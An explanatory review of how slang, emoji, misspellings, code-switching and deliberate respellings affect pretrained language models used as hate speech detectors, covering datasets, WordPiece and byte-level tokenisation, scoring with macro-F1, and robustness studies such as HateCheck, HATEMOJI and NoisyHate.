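# Hate speech detection on informal text: how slang, emoji, misspellings and mixed languages affect pretrained language models

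## What does a hate speech detector do, and what is non-standard text?

A hate speech detector automatically sorts posts and comments by whether they attack people for who they are. Social media platforms use detectors to pick out posts for removal or human review, and researchers use them to estimate how much hate speech a site contains. Most recent detectors use a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned patterns of wording from a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then train the model further on hand-labelled posts.

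The posts often differ greatly from edited prose because people mistype, shorten words, write as they speak, add emoji and hashtags, and change language mid-sentence. Human readers can understand most of this easily, but it causes more errors in software. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews many studies in which misspelt input lowers the accuracy of text classifiers and translation systems. In hate speech detection, a missed post leaves abuse online, and a false alarm can silence somebody who wrote nothing hateful.

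### Hate speech and offensive language

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are". The definition lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and also covers other identity factors, such as disability or sexual orientation. It does not cover attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith. It is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

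Offensive language is the wider class of insults, threats and profanity, whether or not they relate to identity. A driver who swears at traffic, for example, is using offensive language but not hate speech.

Many datasets label only the wider class. The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which is widely used, contains 14,100 English tweets. Under the labelling rules in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019), a single swear word makes a tweet offensive. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports on OffensEval 2019, a competition that used this dataset. OLID's test set has 240 offensive tweets, of which 100 target an individual, 78 target a group, 35 target something like an organisation or an event, and 27 target nobody. Only the 78 that target a group, about a third of the total, could come near the usual idea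 of hate speech, and supporters of a political party count as a group here.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, labelled hate speech and offensive language separately. They collected tweets containing terms from a public lexicon of hate speech and had crowd workers sort 24,802 of them. The workers judged 5% to be hate speech and 76% to be offensive but not hate speech. Davidson and colleagues then trained a classifier that put 90% of tweets in the right class overall, but it missed almost 40% of the hate speech, and more than half of the tweets it labelled as hate speech belonged to other classes.

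This problem persists. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 23 report no definition of what they label. Detectors also do worse on datasets they were not trained on, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) lists differing label definitions among the causes. Results on a dataset of offensive posts are therefore weak evidence about hate speech, even when its users call it a hate speech dataset.

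### From post to label

Take a harmless post: "@sam omg cant stand pineapple on pizzaaa 🙄 #NeverAgain".

1. **Preprocessing** changes the text before the model receives it. A program might replace "@sam" with a placeholder and put everything in lower case. Some developers go further, as Liu, Li and Zou (2019), in *NULI at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, did by turning emoji into English phrases and splitting hashtags into words.
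2. **The tokeniser** splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and swaps each token for a number.
3. **The pretrained model** converts those numbers into long lists of values that depend on the surrounding tokens. "Stand" after "cant" gets different values from "stand" in "taxi stand".
4. **The classifier**, a small final layer, condenses the values into a score, usually between 0 and 1.
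5. **The threshold** turns the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, a post scoring 0.49 passes and a post scoring 0.51 gets a flag.

Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. Perspective API, the toxicity scoring service of Google's Jigsaw unit and a common baseline in research, returns a score and lets its customers set the threshold. If a post's score is close to the threshold, a tiny change in spelling can shift the score enough to flip the label.

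The model in step 3 is typically an encoder such as Google's BERT, which turns text into numbers rather than generating text. It needs fine-tuning, meaning further training on labelled examples, before its score can indicate hate. Liu and colleagues won OffensEval by fine-tuning BERT with only two or three passes through OLID's 13,240 training tweets. The resulting detector applies the dataset's definition of offence, which includes swear words, so using a different definition requires new labels.

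A large language model (LLM), such as the models behind ChatGPT, generates text, so a user can ask it whether a post is hate speech. The prompt contains the post, the question and perhaps a definition of hate speech. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) is an early test of this approach. Prompting requires no fine-tuning, and users can change the definition by editing a sentence. But a bare yes or no gives them no threshold to adjust, and rewording the prompt can change the answer. Developers can also fine-tune an LLM, so the two approaches overlap.

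### Forms of non-standard text

Non-standard text is text that departs from edited prose in any of the ways below.

| Form | What it involves | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Wrong, missing or swapped letters | "intetesting" for "interesting" |
| Abbreviation | A shortened word or phrase | "pls", "idk" |
| Slang | Informal words, or new senses of old ones | "that gig was fire" |
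| Emoji | Pictures beside words or in place of them | "train's late 🙄" |
| Hashtag | Words run together after a # sign | "#ItAnnoysMeWhen" |
| Dialect | Spelling or grammar that follows the speech of a region or community | "nuffin" for "nothing" |
| Code-switching (code-mixing) | Two or more languages in one post or conversation | "Kal party hai, are you coming?" (Hindi for "there's a party tomorrow", then English) |
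| Romanised text | A language with another usual script, in Latin letters | "kal milte hain" (Hindi for "see you tomorrow") |

The forms overlap (the code-switching example is romanised too), and researchers have no agreed list. Sperduti and Moreo found schemes with three to fourteen categories of misspelling. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, drew up twelve categories from the guidelines of four projects that translated social media posts. All four projects corrected spelling and grammar but kept the emoji. They differed on stretched words like "pizzaaa". One project restored the ordinary spelling, while the other three treated the extra letters as part of the message and looked for an equally stretched word in the target language.

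### Accident, convention and disguise

The cause of a non-standard form matters at least as much for hate speech detection as the form itself. A missing letter, for example, may be a typo, a texting habit, or an attempt to get past a filter.

An accidental typo can land on any word, so in a ten-word post where one word determines the label, a single random typo has about a one in ten chance of hitting that word. But typos are hard to learn one by one, because there are so many possible ones and most are rare. Van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord (*A Taxonomy for In-depth Evaluation of Normalization for User Generated Content*) sorted the non-standard words in a set of tweets into fourteen categories and ran a program that tries to restore the standard form. Typos were among the hardest categories, even though most differ from the right word by one letter. The program fixed nearly all the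 missing apostrophes and regular changes to word endings, such as "droppin" for "dropping".

Those word endings are a community convention, and their use varies by age and forum. Nguyen and Grieve (2020), in *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?*, compared pairs of spellings on Twitter and Reddit. They estimated that 16% of the London Twitter users who dropped the final g were 18 or younger, against 7% of those who wrote the same words in full. Reddit users dropped the g in 3.82% of such words in a forum for teenagers and 0.05% in one for legal advice.

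Nguyen and Grieve also trained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word by the words that appear around it. They used a method that ignores spelling, then measured how close each variant's embedding was to that of its standard form, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Common misspellings scored 0.71 on average, dropped g's 0.48 and stretched words 0.46. Misspelled words evidently appear in much the same contexts as their standard forms, while spellings like "goin" and "sooooo" tend to appear in different kinds of conversation. A model can learn this difference, given enough examples. The study kept only spellings that occurred at least twenty times in each dataset, so it doesn't cover one-off typos.

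Regular spelling variations can also be difficult for models. Phonetic respellings such as "hackd" are usually deliberate, but van der Goot and colleagues found them nearly as troublesome as typos. Conventions also carry social information. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) summarises earlier research linking non-standard spelling with youth, informality and non-conformism, and with readers' impressions of lower intelligence. If a detector mishandles a convention, its errors repeatedly affect the community that uses it, whereas errors caused by typos are spread more evenly across users.

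Disguised text is the hardest kind for a detector because a writer who wants to avoid moderation changes only the word that would give the post away. Yin and Zubiaga describe two kinds of disguise. Writers alter the spelling of offensive words, or they use code words, which are ordinary words that take on a hateful meaning inside a group. Training data tends to contain few examples of either. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of their 135 datasets used keyword searches to find posts, and a keyword search misses any spelling or code word that is not on its list.

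### Scoring a detector

Liu and colleagues' winning entry in OffensEval 2019 shows how researchers score detectors. A table called a confusion matrix compares the model's labels with the human labels on 860 test tweets.

| | Model: inoffensive | Model: offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: inoffensive | 563 | 57 | 620 |
| Humans: offensive | 61 | 179 | 240 |

Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right. The model flagged 57 + 179 = 236 tweets as offensive, so its precision is 179/236, or 0.758. Recall is the share of the offensive tweets that it found: 179/240, or 0.746. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

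F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 0.752 for the offensive class. The same calculations for the inoffensive class give a precision of 563/624 (0.902), a recall of 563/620 (0.908) and an F1 of 0.905. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, (0.905 + 0.752)/2 = 0.829.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is higher here, at 0.863. But a program that called every tweet inoffensive would have an accuracy of 0.72 without detecting a single offensive tweet. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.42, because its F1 for the offensive class would be zero. Zampieri and colleagues therefore ranked the 104 teams by macro-F1.

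The runner-up scored 0.815, and the winner would have dropped to that level if it had missed eight more tweets, so small gaps on a test set of this size mean little. The share of offensive posts also matters. Offensive tweets make up 28% of the test set, but Yin and Zubiaga put offensive content at under 3% of social media. If the winning model kept the same error rates on 10,000 posts of which 300 were offensive, it would catch about 224 of the offensive posts and wrongly flag about 892 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

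### Testing for robustness

A single macro-F1 cannot show which errors come from informal writing. Researchers have two main ways to find out.

A functional test is a set of simple cases that checks one specific ability. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* gives the examples "I hate women", which a detector should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for *HateCheck*, with 3,728 cases in all, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. The results for two commercial detectors showed weaknesses that an average score would hide. Perspective caught every direct threat but was right on only 3.8% of negated statements, such as a sentence saying that no member of a group deserves to die. SiftNinja flagged almost nothing,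 so it was right on 96.2% of the negated statements but caught only 4.5% of the threats.

Five of the HateCheck tests use altered spelling, and all five contain only hateful cases. A detector that flagged every altered spelling as hateful would pass them all, so scores on these tests need to be read alongside results on harmless informal posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script.

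A paired test compares a detector's results on the same content written in two forms, such as standard and non-standard spelling. If the detector labels 90% of the standard versions correctly and 70% of the altered ones, the change of form accounts for the 20-point loss, since topic and target stay the same. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) did this for emoji in *HATEMOJI*. Their test cases include hateful sentences containing an emoji, paired with versions that use a word instead.

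The weak point of a paired test is its assumption that both versions of a post have the same content. In one group of Kirk and colleagues' cases, a hostile emoji after a neutral sentence is the only hateful part of the post, so removing it changes the correct label. The source of the altered text also matters. Many studies generate misspellings with an algorithm, but Ye and Le (2023) argue in *NoisyHate* that these do not capture all the ways people alter words. They built their test set from spellings that users had written on social platforms.

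## Why are models trained on clean text unprepared for informal posts?

A pretrained model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and has learned patterns in how those tokens are used together. Both depend on the text its developers collected. If that text contains little like "omg ur so stupd lol", the tokeniser splits the unusual words into pieces that rarely appeared in that order during pretraining. Fine-tuning partly fixes this, mostly for words that appear in the labelled posts.

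### What the models learned from

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their model by hiding 15% of the tokens in a passage and making it predict them from the rest. Such a model learns about a word from the passages that contain it, so the choice of passages matters. BERT's came from books and the running text of English Wikipedia, without lists, tables or headers. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) learned from Wikipedia alone. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained a later encoder, *RoBERTa*, on much broader sources. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did the same with its multilingual relative, XLM-R, in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*.

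| Model | Pretraining text |
|---|---|
| BERT | Books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), 16 GB in all |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in about 100 languages |
| RoBERTa | BERT's 16 GB, plus news articles (76 GB), web pages linked from Reddit (38 GB) and story-like web text (31 GB) |
| XLM-R | Over 2,000 GB of filtered web pages in 100 languages |

BERT was trained only on Wikipedia and books, but that text makes up only about a tenth of RoBERTa's training data. Nearly half of RoBERTa's data is news. The Reddit portion is text from pages that Reddit users linked to, where the link got at least three upvotes, not what the users wrote to each other.

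XLM-R's web text went through a filter that works against informal writing. Conneau and colleagues followed the method of Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, who trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and then measured how badly it predicted each web page. A page that reads like Wikipedia gets a good score. Wenzek and colleagues sorted the pages of each language into thirds by this score, and found that journalism tended to land in the top third while blog comments with "spoken-like text" landed in the bottom one. They had a reason for preferring the top. Word embeddings trained on the top third of the English pages got 77.9% on a standard test of word analogies, against 62.0% for the bottom third. But a test like that rewards knowledge of standard English, and says nothing about whether the bottom third would help with tweets. (Wenzek and colleagues kept the low-scoring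 pages in their own collection, on the grounds that somebody might need them.)

The same method keeps a page only if a language identifier gives at least one language a score above 0.5. This rule seems likely to remove some pages that mix languages, although XLM-R's training text includes romanised Hindi.

"Clean" is therefore a matter of degree. Even the tidier collections contain some typos, and web text contains many. But none of the four models was trained on a large, deliberately collected set of social media posts.

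### How WordPiece splits a word

BERT's tokeniser uses a method called WordPiece. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenisation, traces it to work from 2012 on Japanese and Korean, which software cannot simply split at spaces. BERT's version has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, some of them whole words and some of them fragments. Fragments that continue a word carry the mark "##". Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, set out the procedure:

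1. Split the text into words at spaces and punctuation.
2. Find the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, and cut it off.
3. Do the same with what remains, now using only entries marked "##".
4. Stop when no letters are left. If at any point nothing matches, throw away the pieces and replace the entire word with a single "unknown" token.

Take a toy vocabulary with four entries: "stupid", "st", "##up" and "##d". The word "stupid" matches an entry in full, so it stays one token. For "stupd", the program tries "stupd", "stup" and "stu" without success, then matches "st". That leaves "upd". There is no "##upd", but there is an "##up", and then a "##d". One missing letter has turned one token into three: "st", "##up", "##d". (BERT's real vocabulary is far bigger and may split the word differently.)

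The method is greedy. It takes the longest match and never goes back to try another, so the position of an error matters. In the toy vocabulary, "stupidd" becomes "stupid" and "##d", which keeps the token for the whole word, but an error near the beginning or middle of the word loses that token.

Splitting the misspelling "stupd" into "st", "##up" and "##d" matters because the model receives only a number for each token, not its letters. Each number points to a row of values in a table. Pretraining adjusted the row for "stupid" every time the word came up, so that row reflects thousands of contexts in which people called things stupid. The rows for "st", "##up" and "##d" reflect other words. Later layers of the model combine tokens with their neighbours and might still infer the meaning from a context such as "what a ___ idea", but the table would have supplied that meaning directly if the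 word had been spelled correctly.

In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared the vector for "assignment" with those for its parts, "assign" and "ment", and found a similarity of only 0.21, where 1 means the same direction. For "import", split into "im" and "port", it was 0.13.

A tokeniser can split a word without losing its meaning. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give the example of "communicates", which BERT's tokeniser divides into "communicate" and "##s". Both parts keep their usual sense. But the misspelling "natuee", for "nature", becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e", and these pieces don't convey the meaning of "nature".

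### Characters that are not in the vocabulary

In step 4, the program replaces a whole word with the unknown token even if it has recognised part of it. With the toy vocabulary, it finds "stupid" in "stupidz", but there is no "##z", so "stupid" is lost too. BERT's real vocabulary includes single letters, so ordinary misspellings are split into pieces instead. A symbol that the vocabulary lacks still becomes the unknown token, so the model cannot distinguish two different missing symbols.

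Kumar and colleagues found that BERT does better when its tokeniser splits misspelt words into fragments, even meaningless ones, than when it treats them as unknown. They compared WordPiece, BERT's usual tokeniser, with one that splits only at spaces, so that every misspelt word became unknown. The task was to rate how similar two sentences are. With typos in 10% of characters, the correlation with human ratings was 0.65 with WordPiece and 0.41 with the other tokeniser. The comparison favours WordPiece somewhat because BERT was trained with it. Even on clean text, the correlation was 0.89 with WordPiece and 0.69 with the other tokeniser.

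RoBERTa avoids unknown tokens by working with bytes. Computers store every character, in any script, as one to four bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. A tokeniser whose vocabulary includes all 256 can therefore represent any text. RoBERTa's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. After enough merges, common words become single tokens, and the finished vocabulary has about 50,000 entries.

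Byte-level tokenisation lets a model represent any symbol, but it doesn't supply the symbol's meaning. If a symbol never occurred in pretraining, the model receives a string of bytes that it hasn't learned to associate with anything. Misspelt words are still split into pieces, because only frequent strings get their own token. In early experiments, Liu, Ott and colleagues found only slight differences between the two kinds of tokeniser, with the byte-level one a little worse on some tasks, but they adopted it because it can encode any text.

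Informal spellings can also benefit from being frequent. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser built from web pages full of the typo "teh" may well give "teh" its own token, while one built from edited text probably won't.

### Four causes of error

A detector can miss an insult containing a misspelling for at least four different reasons, which need different fixes. The tokeniser is one obvious possible cause.

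| Cause | Example | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Split tokens | "stupd" becomes three tokens | Keep the text the same and change only how it splits |
| Words or senses rare in pretraining | "sick" as praise | Keep the tokeniser and labelled posts, and change the pretraining text |
| Gaps in the labelled data | No training post contains "stupd" | Keep the pretrained model, and add labelled posts that contain the form |
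| Wrong or biased labels | An annotator takes friendly slang for abuse | Keep the posts, have people who know the slang relabel them, then retrain and rescore |

The second cause can occur without the first. "Sick" is the same single token in "I feel sick" and "that gig was sick", so no tokeniser could tell the senses apart. The third experiment is harder to interpret because extra labelled posts can make up for a badly split word or a rare one. If scores rise, the extra posts helped, but a shortage of them may not have caused the original errors.

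*A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) examines the errors of several models on hate speech, offensive language and sentiment. Most of the causes it lists are also in the table: slang words split by the tokeniser, double meanings such as "sick", variable spelling, and labels that people could reasonably dispute. It also lists tweets that consist mostly of links. When the tokeniser had split a slang term, the model usually classified the tweet as harmless.

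Kolla and colleagues tested whether keeping slang words whole improves detection. They added the words of an online slang dictionary to the vocabulary of BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets, so that the tokeniser no longer split them. Compared with the unmodified model, F1 fell from 0.802 to 0.762 on hate speech against women and immigrants, and from 0.675 to 0.635 on offensive language. This is probably because a new token starts without any learned meaning, and the model has few chances to learn one from 8,000 training tweets.

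Wrong labels are a separate problem that changing the text or the tokeniser cannot fix. A model trained on them learns the wrong rule, and if they are in the test set, correct predictions are counted as errors. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* that automatic methods for handling wrong training labels do not always help BERT classifiers and can make results worse.

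### How much harm does splitting do by itself?

Claims that BERT cannot handle typos usually start from a study by Kumar and colleagues. They replaced a set percentage of characters with neighbouring keys, such as "d" with "s" or "f", then fine-tuned and tested BERT on the altered text. Two of the three tasks were to tell positive from negative film reviews, one using full reviews and the other short extracts. The third was the sentence similarity task.

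| Characters replaced | Five-letter words affected | Full reviews (F1) | Short extracts (F1) | Sentence similarity (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The second column is calculated on the assumption that each character has the same independent chance of replacement. The test is harsher than the percentages suggest, because replacing 10% of characters puts an error in about 40% of five-letter words, which is a lot even for a hurried text message.

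Kumar and colleagues added the typos before dividing the data, so the training examples were as noisy as the test examples. BERT still did badly after training on thousands of labelled examples of misspelt text, which a simple mismatch between clean training and noisy testing cannot explain. However, random typos rarely repeat, so most of the misspellings in the test set would still have been new to the model.

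Kumar and colleagues blame the WordPiece tokenizer for the model's trouble with typos. Their main experiment can't establish this, because a typo changes how WordPiece splits a word and also removes information from the text. Separating the two effects requires changing the split without changing the spelling.

Most strings can be split into tokens in many ways. A tokeniser that normally keeps "cat" whole could also split it into "c" and "at", or into three single letters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three LLMs on 20 standard benchmarks, using correctly spelt English with random splits throughout. They then repeated the test with every word split into single characters.

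| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Every word in the text could be split in an unusual way, compared with one or two in a typical post, so these losses are surprisingly small for the best model, though not for OLMo. However, all three models had gone through instruction tuning, the stage in which developers teach a model to answer requests. Models without that stage produced gibberish when given single characters. According to Zheng and colleagues, such a model treats the strange splits as misspellings and, because it has learned only to continue a text, continues with more misspellings. An encoder such as BERT doesn't generate text and has no such stage, so the result doesn't carry over to it directly.

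Unusual word splits may do more harm in languages other than English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran the same kind of test in 27 languages. With random splits, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its performance on average and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%. Llama's loss is about twice that in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, though the benchmarks differ. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. Further training on varied splits reduced the losses, and training on English alone helped in the other languages too. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from ordinary training, in which each word is always split the same way.

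### Would a different tokeniser help?

Comparing BERT with RoBERTa cannot isolate the tokeniser's effect, because the two also differ in training text and in many other ways. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, the same collection of text and matching starting values, changing only the tokeniser. They tested the models on easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers had rewritten the questions with realistic errors. The drops in accuracy below are relative to each model's accuracy on clean questions, and cover three tokenisers and the average of all 14. "Noise" includes typos, spacing mistakes and scanning errors.

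| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (WordPiece) | 11% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-2 (byte-pair encoding, the design RoBERTa follows) | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| ByT5 (single bytes, no merging) | 4% | 14% | 18% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% |

One wrong letter changes only a byte or two in ByT5's tokeniser, whereas it can change how a subword tokeniser splits the whole word. However, ByT5's tokeniser produces much longer sequences. When both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, the ByT5 model processed about 100 GB of text, and the model with Google's Gemma-2 tokeniser processed 471 GB.

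Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the design of the tokeniser matters more than the size of the model. Their comparison of sizes gives this some support. With one tokeniser, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. But their results also suggest that most of the damage from noise remains after a change of tokeniser. The ByT5 model, which has no subwords to break, still lost 14% to English noise, only slightly less than the average. The best of the 14 tokenisers, the little-used TokenMonster, lost 10%. Small differences in these results may not be reliable, because the general-knowledge part of the benchmark was built from only 40 questions.

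A rare test of this kind on hate speech gave a similar result. *Hate and Toxic Speech Detection in Slovak* (Držík and Kelebercová, 2025) compared two small RoBERTa models that differed only in tokeniser. One used standard byte-pair encoding, and the other kept the roots of Slovak words intact. On 9,401 posts labelled for hate speech, the F1 for the hateful class was 0.553 with byte-pair encoding and 0.554 with the root-preserving tokeniser. On toxic comments, the root-preserving tokeniser was ahead by half a percentage point overall. Both models missed about half of the hateful posts, which the researchers attribute to the data, where hateful posts were a minority and often relied on irony or allusion. They also note that people online leave out accents and respell words, which undermines a tokeniser that depends on recognising roots. They cleaned the posts first, so the test may understate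 any difference on raw text.

### Misspellings in large language models

Missing information may explain some of the loss that splitting does not. Chai and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 models fit this idea. In one condition they shuffled neighbouring letters inside words, and in another they added, deleted and replaced characters at random. Both conditions break up the usual tokens, but shuffling keeps all the letters. The models performed much better on the shuffled text, and GPT-4 Turbo stayed close to its normal accuracy. Every model, whatever its size, got noticeably worse with random changes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two conditions altered different shares of the text.

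Random changes are also unlike human mistakes. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates human typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping letters typed by different hands. On average, English readers judged 10 of its 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard. The models also did better with the realistic typos. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text contained similar typos, which would make this a small example of the second cause.

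One study tested 18 open LLMs in 12 languages, adding typos equal to 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words. The lowest level is about one typo in a ten-word post, which is much milder than most of Kumar and colleagues' conditions. At that level, the Qwen models' scores on a reading comprehension test still fell from just over 50 to about 45. On school mathematics problems, their scores fell from around 40 with clean text to around 27 at the highest level, even though the program that added the typos left all numbers unchanged.

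Larger models did better in some families. In Gemma, the loss shrank from 9.9% in the smallest model to 3.7% in the largest, which seems to conflict with Altıntaş and colleagues' finding that size makes little difference. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but sometimes made models more fragile with typos, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that it made them more robust to odd splits. The two results are compatible if misspellings and odd splits are different problems for a model. Most of the models in these studies are small by the standards of late 2026. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests and rates GPT-4 the most resilient of the models they covered. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most of the evidence concerns English. Japanese and Chinese writers type through software that converts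 sounds into characters, so a typing mistake can produce an entirely different word.

The task closest to hate speech detection in Zhao and colleagues' study is language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another and picks from a few fixed labels. Performance also held up best on this task. The Qwen models' scores barely changed at the 10% level, and even the mainly English OLMo models lost less than ten points at 70%. These results may not carry over to hate speech detectors. A model can lose one word in a pair of full sentences because the evidence for the right answer usually lies in several, but in a short abusive post the evidence may lie in a single word, the one that a disguised spelling alters.

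## How much do misspellings and altered spellings lower accuracy?

A detector's loss of accuracy depends mostly on which words have their spelling changed. Published losses range from under one percentage point to more than forty, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the words to alter.

A simple formula shows why. For posts that a detector would have caught in ordinary spelling:

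share newly missed = (chance that the change hits a decisive word) × (chance that the detector then misses the post)

The effect of misspellings on accuracy depends on which words they alter. Suppose each hateful post has ten words, one of which makes it hateful, and the detector misses half of the posts in which that word is misspelt. If each post has one typo in a random word, the detector misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of posts because of typos. If writers always misspell the hateful word, it misses 50%.

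| Source of the changes | What the result estimates |
|---|---|
| A program damages letters at random | Loss from careless typing |
| Researchers collect spellings that people have used online | Loss from real habits and disguises |
| Researchers alter the words that matter most to the label | Loss when a writer tries to hide an insult |

Some tests combine these. A researcher can, for example, put a spelling that people have used in place of the most important word.

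### Random typing errors

Abusager and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, damaged 3,000 tweets in six ways, at three rates each. They compared an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa with their extended version, RoBERTa-OTA. On the undamaged tweets, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 97.49% and RoBERTa-OTA had 98.53%. The table gives F1 at the lowest and highest rates of damage.

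| Change | Rates | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters inserted | 5%, 15% | 93.37, 81.20 | 95.40, 85.82 |
| Characters replaced | 5%, 15% | 92.25, 79.02 | 93.92, 81.77 |
| Characters deleted | 5%, 15% | 92.56, 76.17 | 94.19, 79.64 |
| Whole words deleted | 10%, 30% | 94.22, 87.10 | 94.45, 87.76 |
| Abbreviations | 10%, 30% | 97.08, 96.84 | 98.36, 98.36 |
| Slang | 10%, 30% | 97.52, 97.52 | 98.53, 98.53 |

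At a 15% character insertion rate, RoBERTa loses 16.3 points and RoBERTa-OTA loses 12.7. The tweets in this dataset average about 147 characters, so that rate means about 22 errors per tweet. At a 5% rate, which means about seven errors per tweet and is still careless typing, RoBERTa loses four or five points.

Changing 10% of characters, which damages about four in ten five-letter words, lowered RoBERTa's score by 10 to 12 points. Deleting 30% of the words lowered it by 10.4, as the row for deleted words shows. So a misspelt word seems to help the model only a little more than a missing one, and the scores don't fall further because a tweet usually contains other clues.

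The slang result is much weaker evidence. Abusager and Saquer present it as resilience, but the scores are identical at replacement rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and a real effect should grow with the rate. The most likely explanation is that few of the tweets contained a word their program could replace.

The paper's explanation for RoBERTa-OTA's smaller losses in accuracy is also doubtful. The paper attributes them to the knowledge in a small added network, which encodes facts about the categories of hate speech, such as whether each one involves religion. By the paper's own description, this network takes no input from the tweet, so it contributes the same numbers every time and can't help recover a damaged word. The other added layers are a more plausible source of the gain.

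The task also differs from ordinary detection because the dataset has no harmless class. The models only had to decide whether a tweet targeted age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else, so the results don't show how much hate speech a detector would miss because of typos. The clean scores are also suspiciously high. RoBERTa's F1 was 97.49% here, but 95.04% when Abusager and Saquer tested it on tweets held out from training, so some of the 3,000 tweets may have been in the training data.

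### NoisyHate: human spellings of decisive words

In NoisyHate, Ye and Le put social media users' own spellings where they would do the most damage:

1. They started with the Jigsaw dataset, about two million public comments with toxicity ratings, and removed any sentence that contained non-standard words.
2. They fine-tuned BERT on the dataset, then left out one word of a sentence at a time to find the word that affected BERT's score most.
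3. They replaced that word with a spelling from social media, using an algorithm that groups spellings by sound and appearance. They gave rarer kinds of spelling a higher chance of selection. This produced 2,120 sentences.
4. They asked five crowd workers to compare each sentence with the original, click on the altered word, and rate how believable the change was. Removing the tasks in which workers failed to find the word left 1,707 sentences, and 1,339 of those had good ratings.

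There are five kinds of change: repeated letters, missing letters, symbols or digits in place of letters, capitals in the middle of a word, and capitals that spell a second word, as in "repubLIEcans". Workers kept 88.8% of the sentences with a second word in capitals, but under 70% of those with symbols or missing letters. Changes that people can read easily are therefore overrepresented in the final set.

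Every sentence in NoisyHate is toxic, so accuracy here is the share of toxic sentences that a detector catches. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective had the lowest accuracy on the original sentences (81.4%) but the highest on the altered versions (67.2%), a loss of 14.2 points. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets had the highest accuracy on the originals, at 91.5%. BERT came second on the altered versions with 55.7%, so RoBERTa caught at most that share and lost at least 35.8 points.

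Some of Perspective's lead may come from how Ye and Le chose which words to alter. They used BERT to choose them, which puts BERT at a disadvantage, and perhaps RoBERTa too, since it has a similar design. Perspective's scores may have depended on other words in the same sentences.

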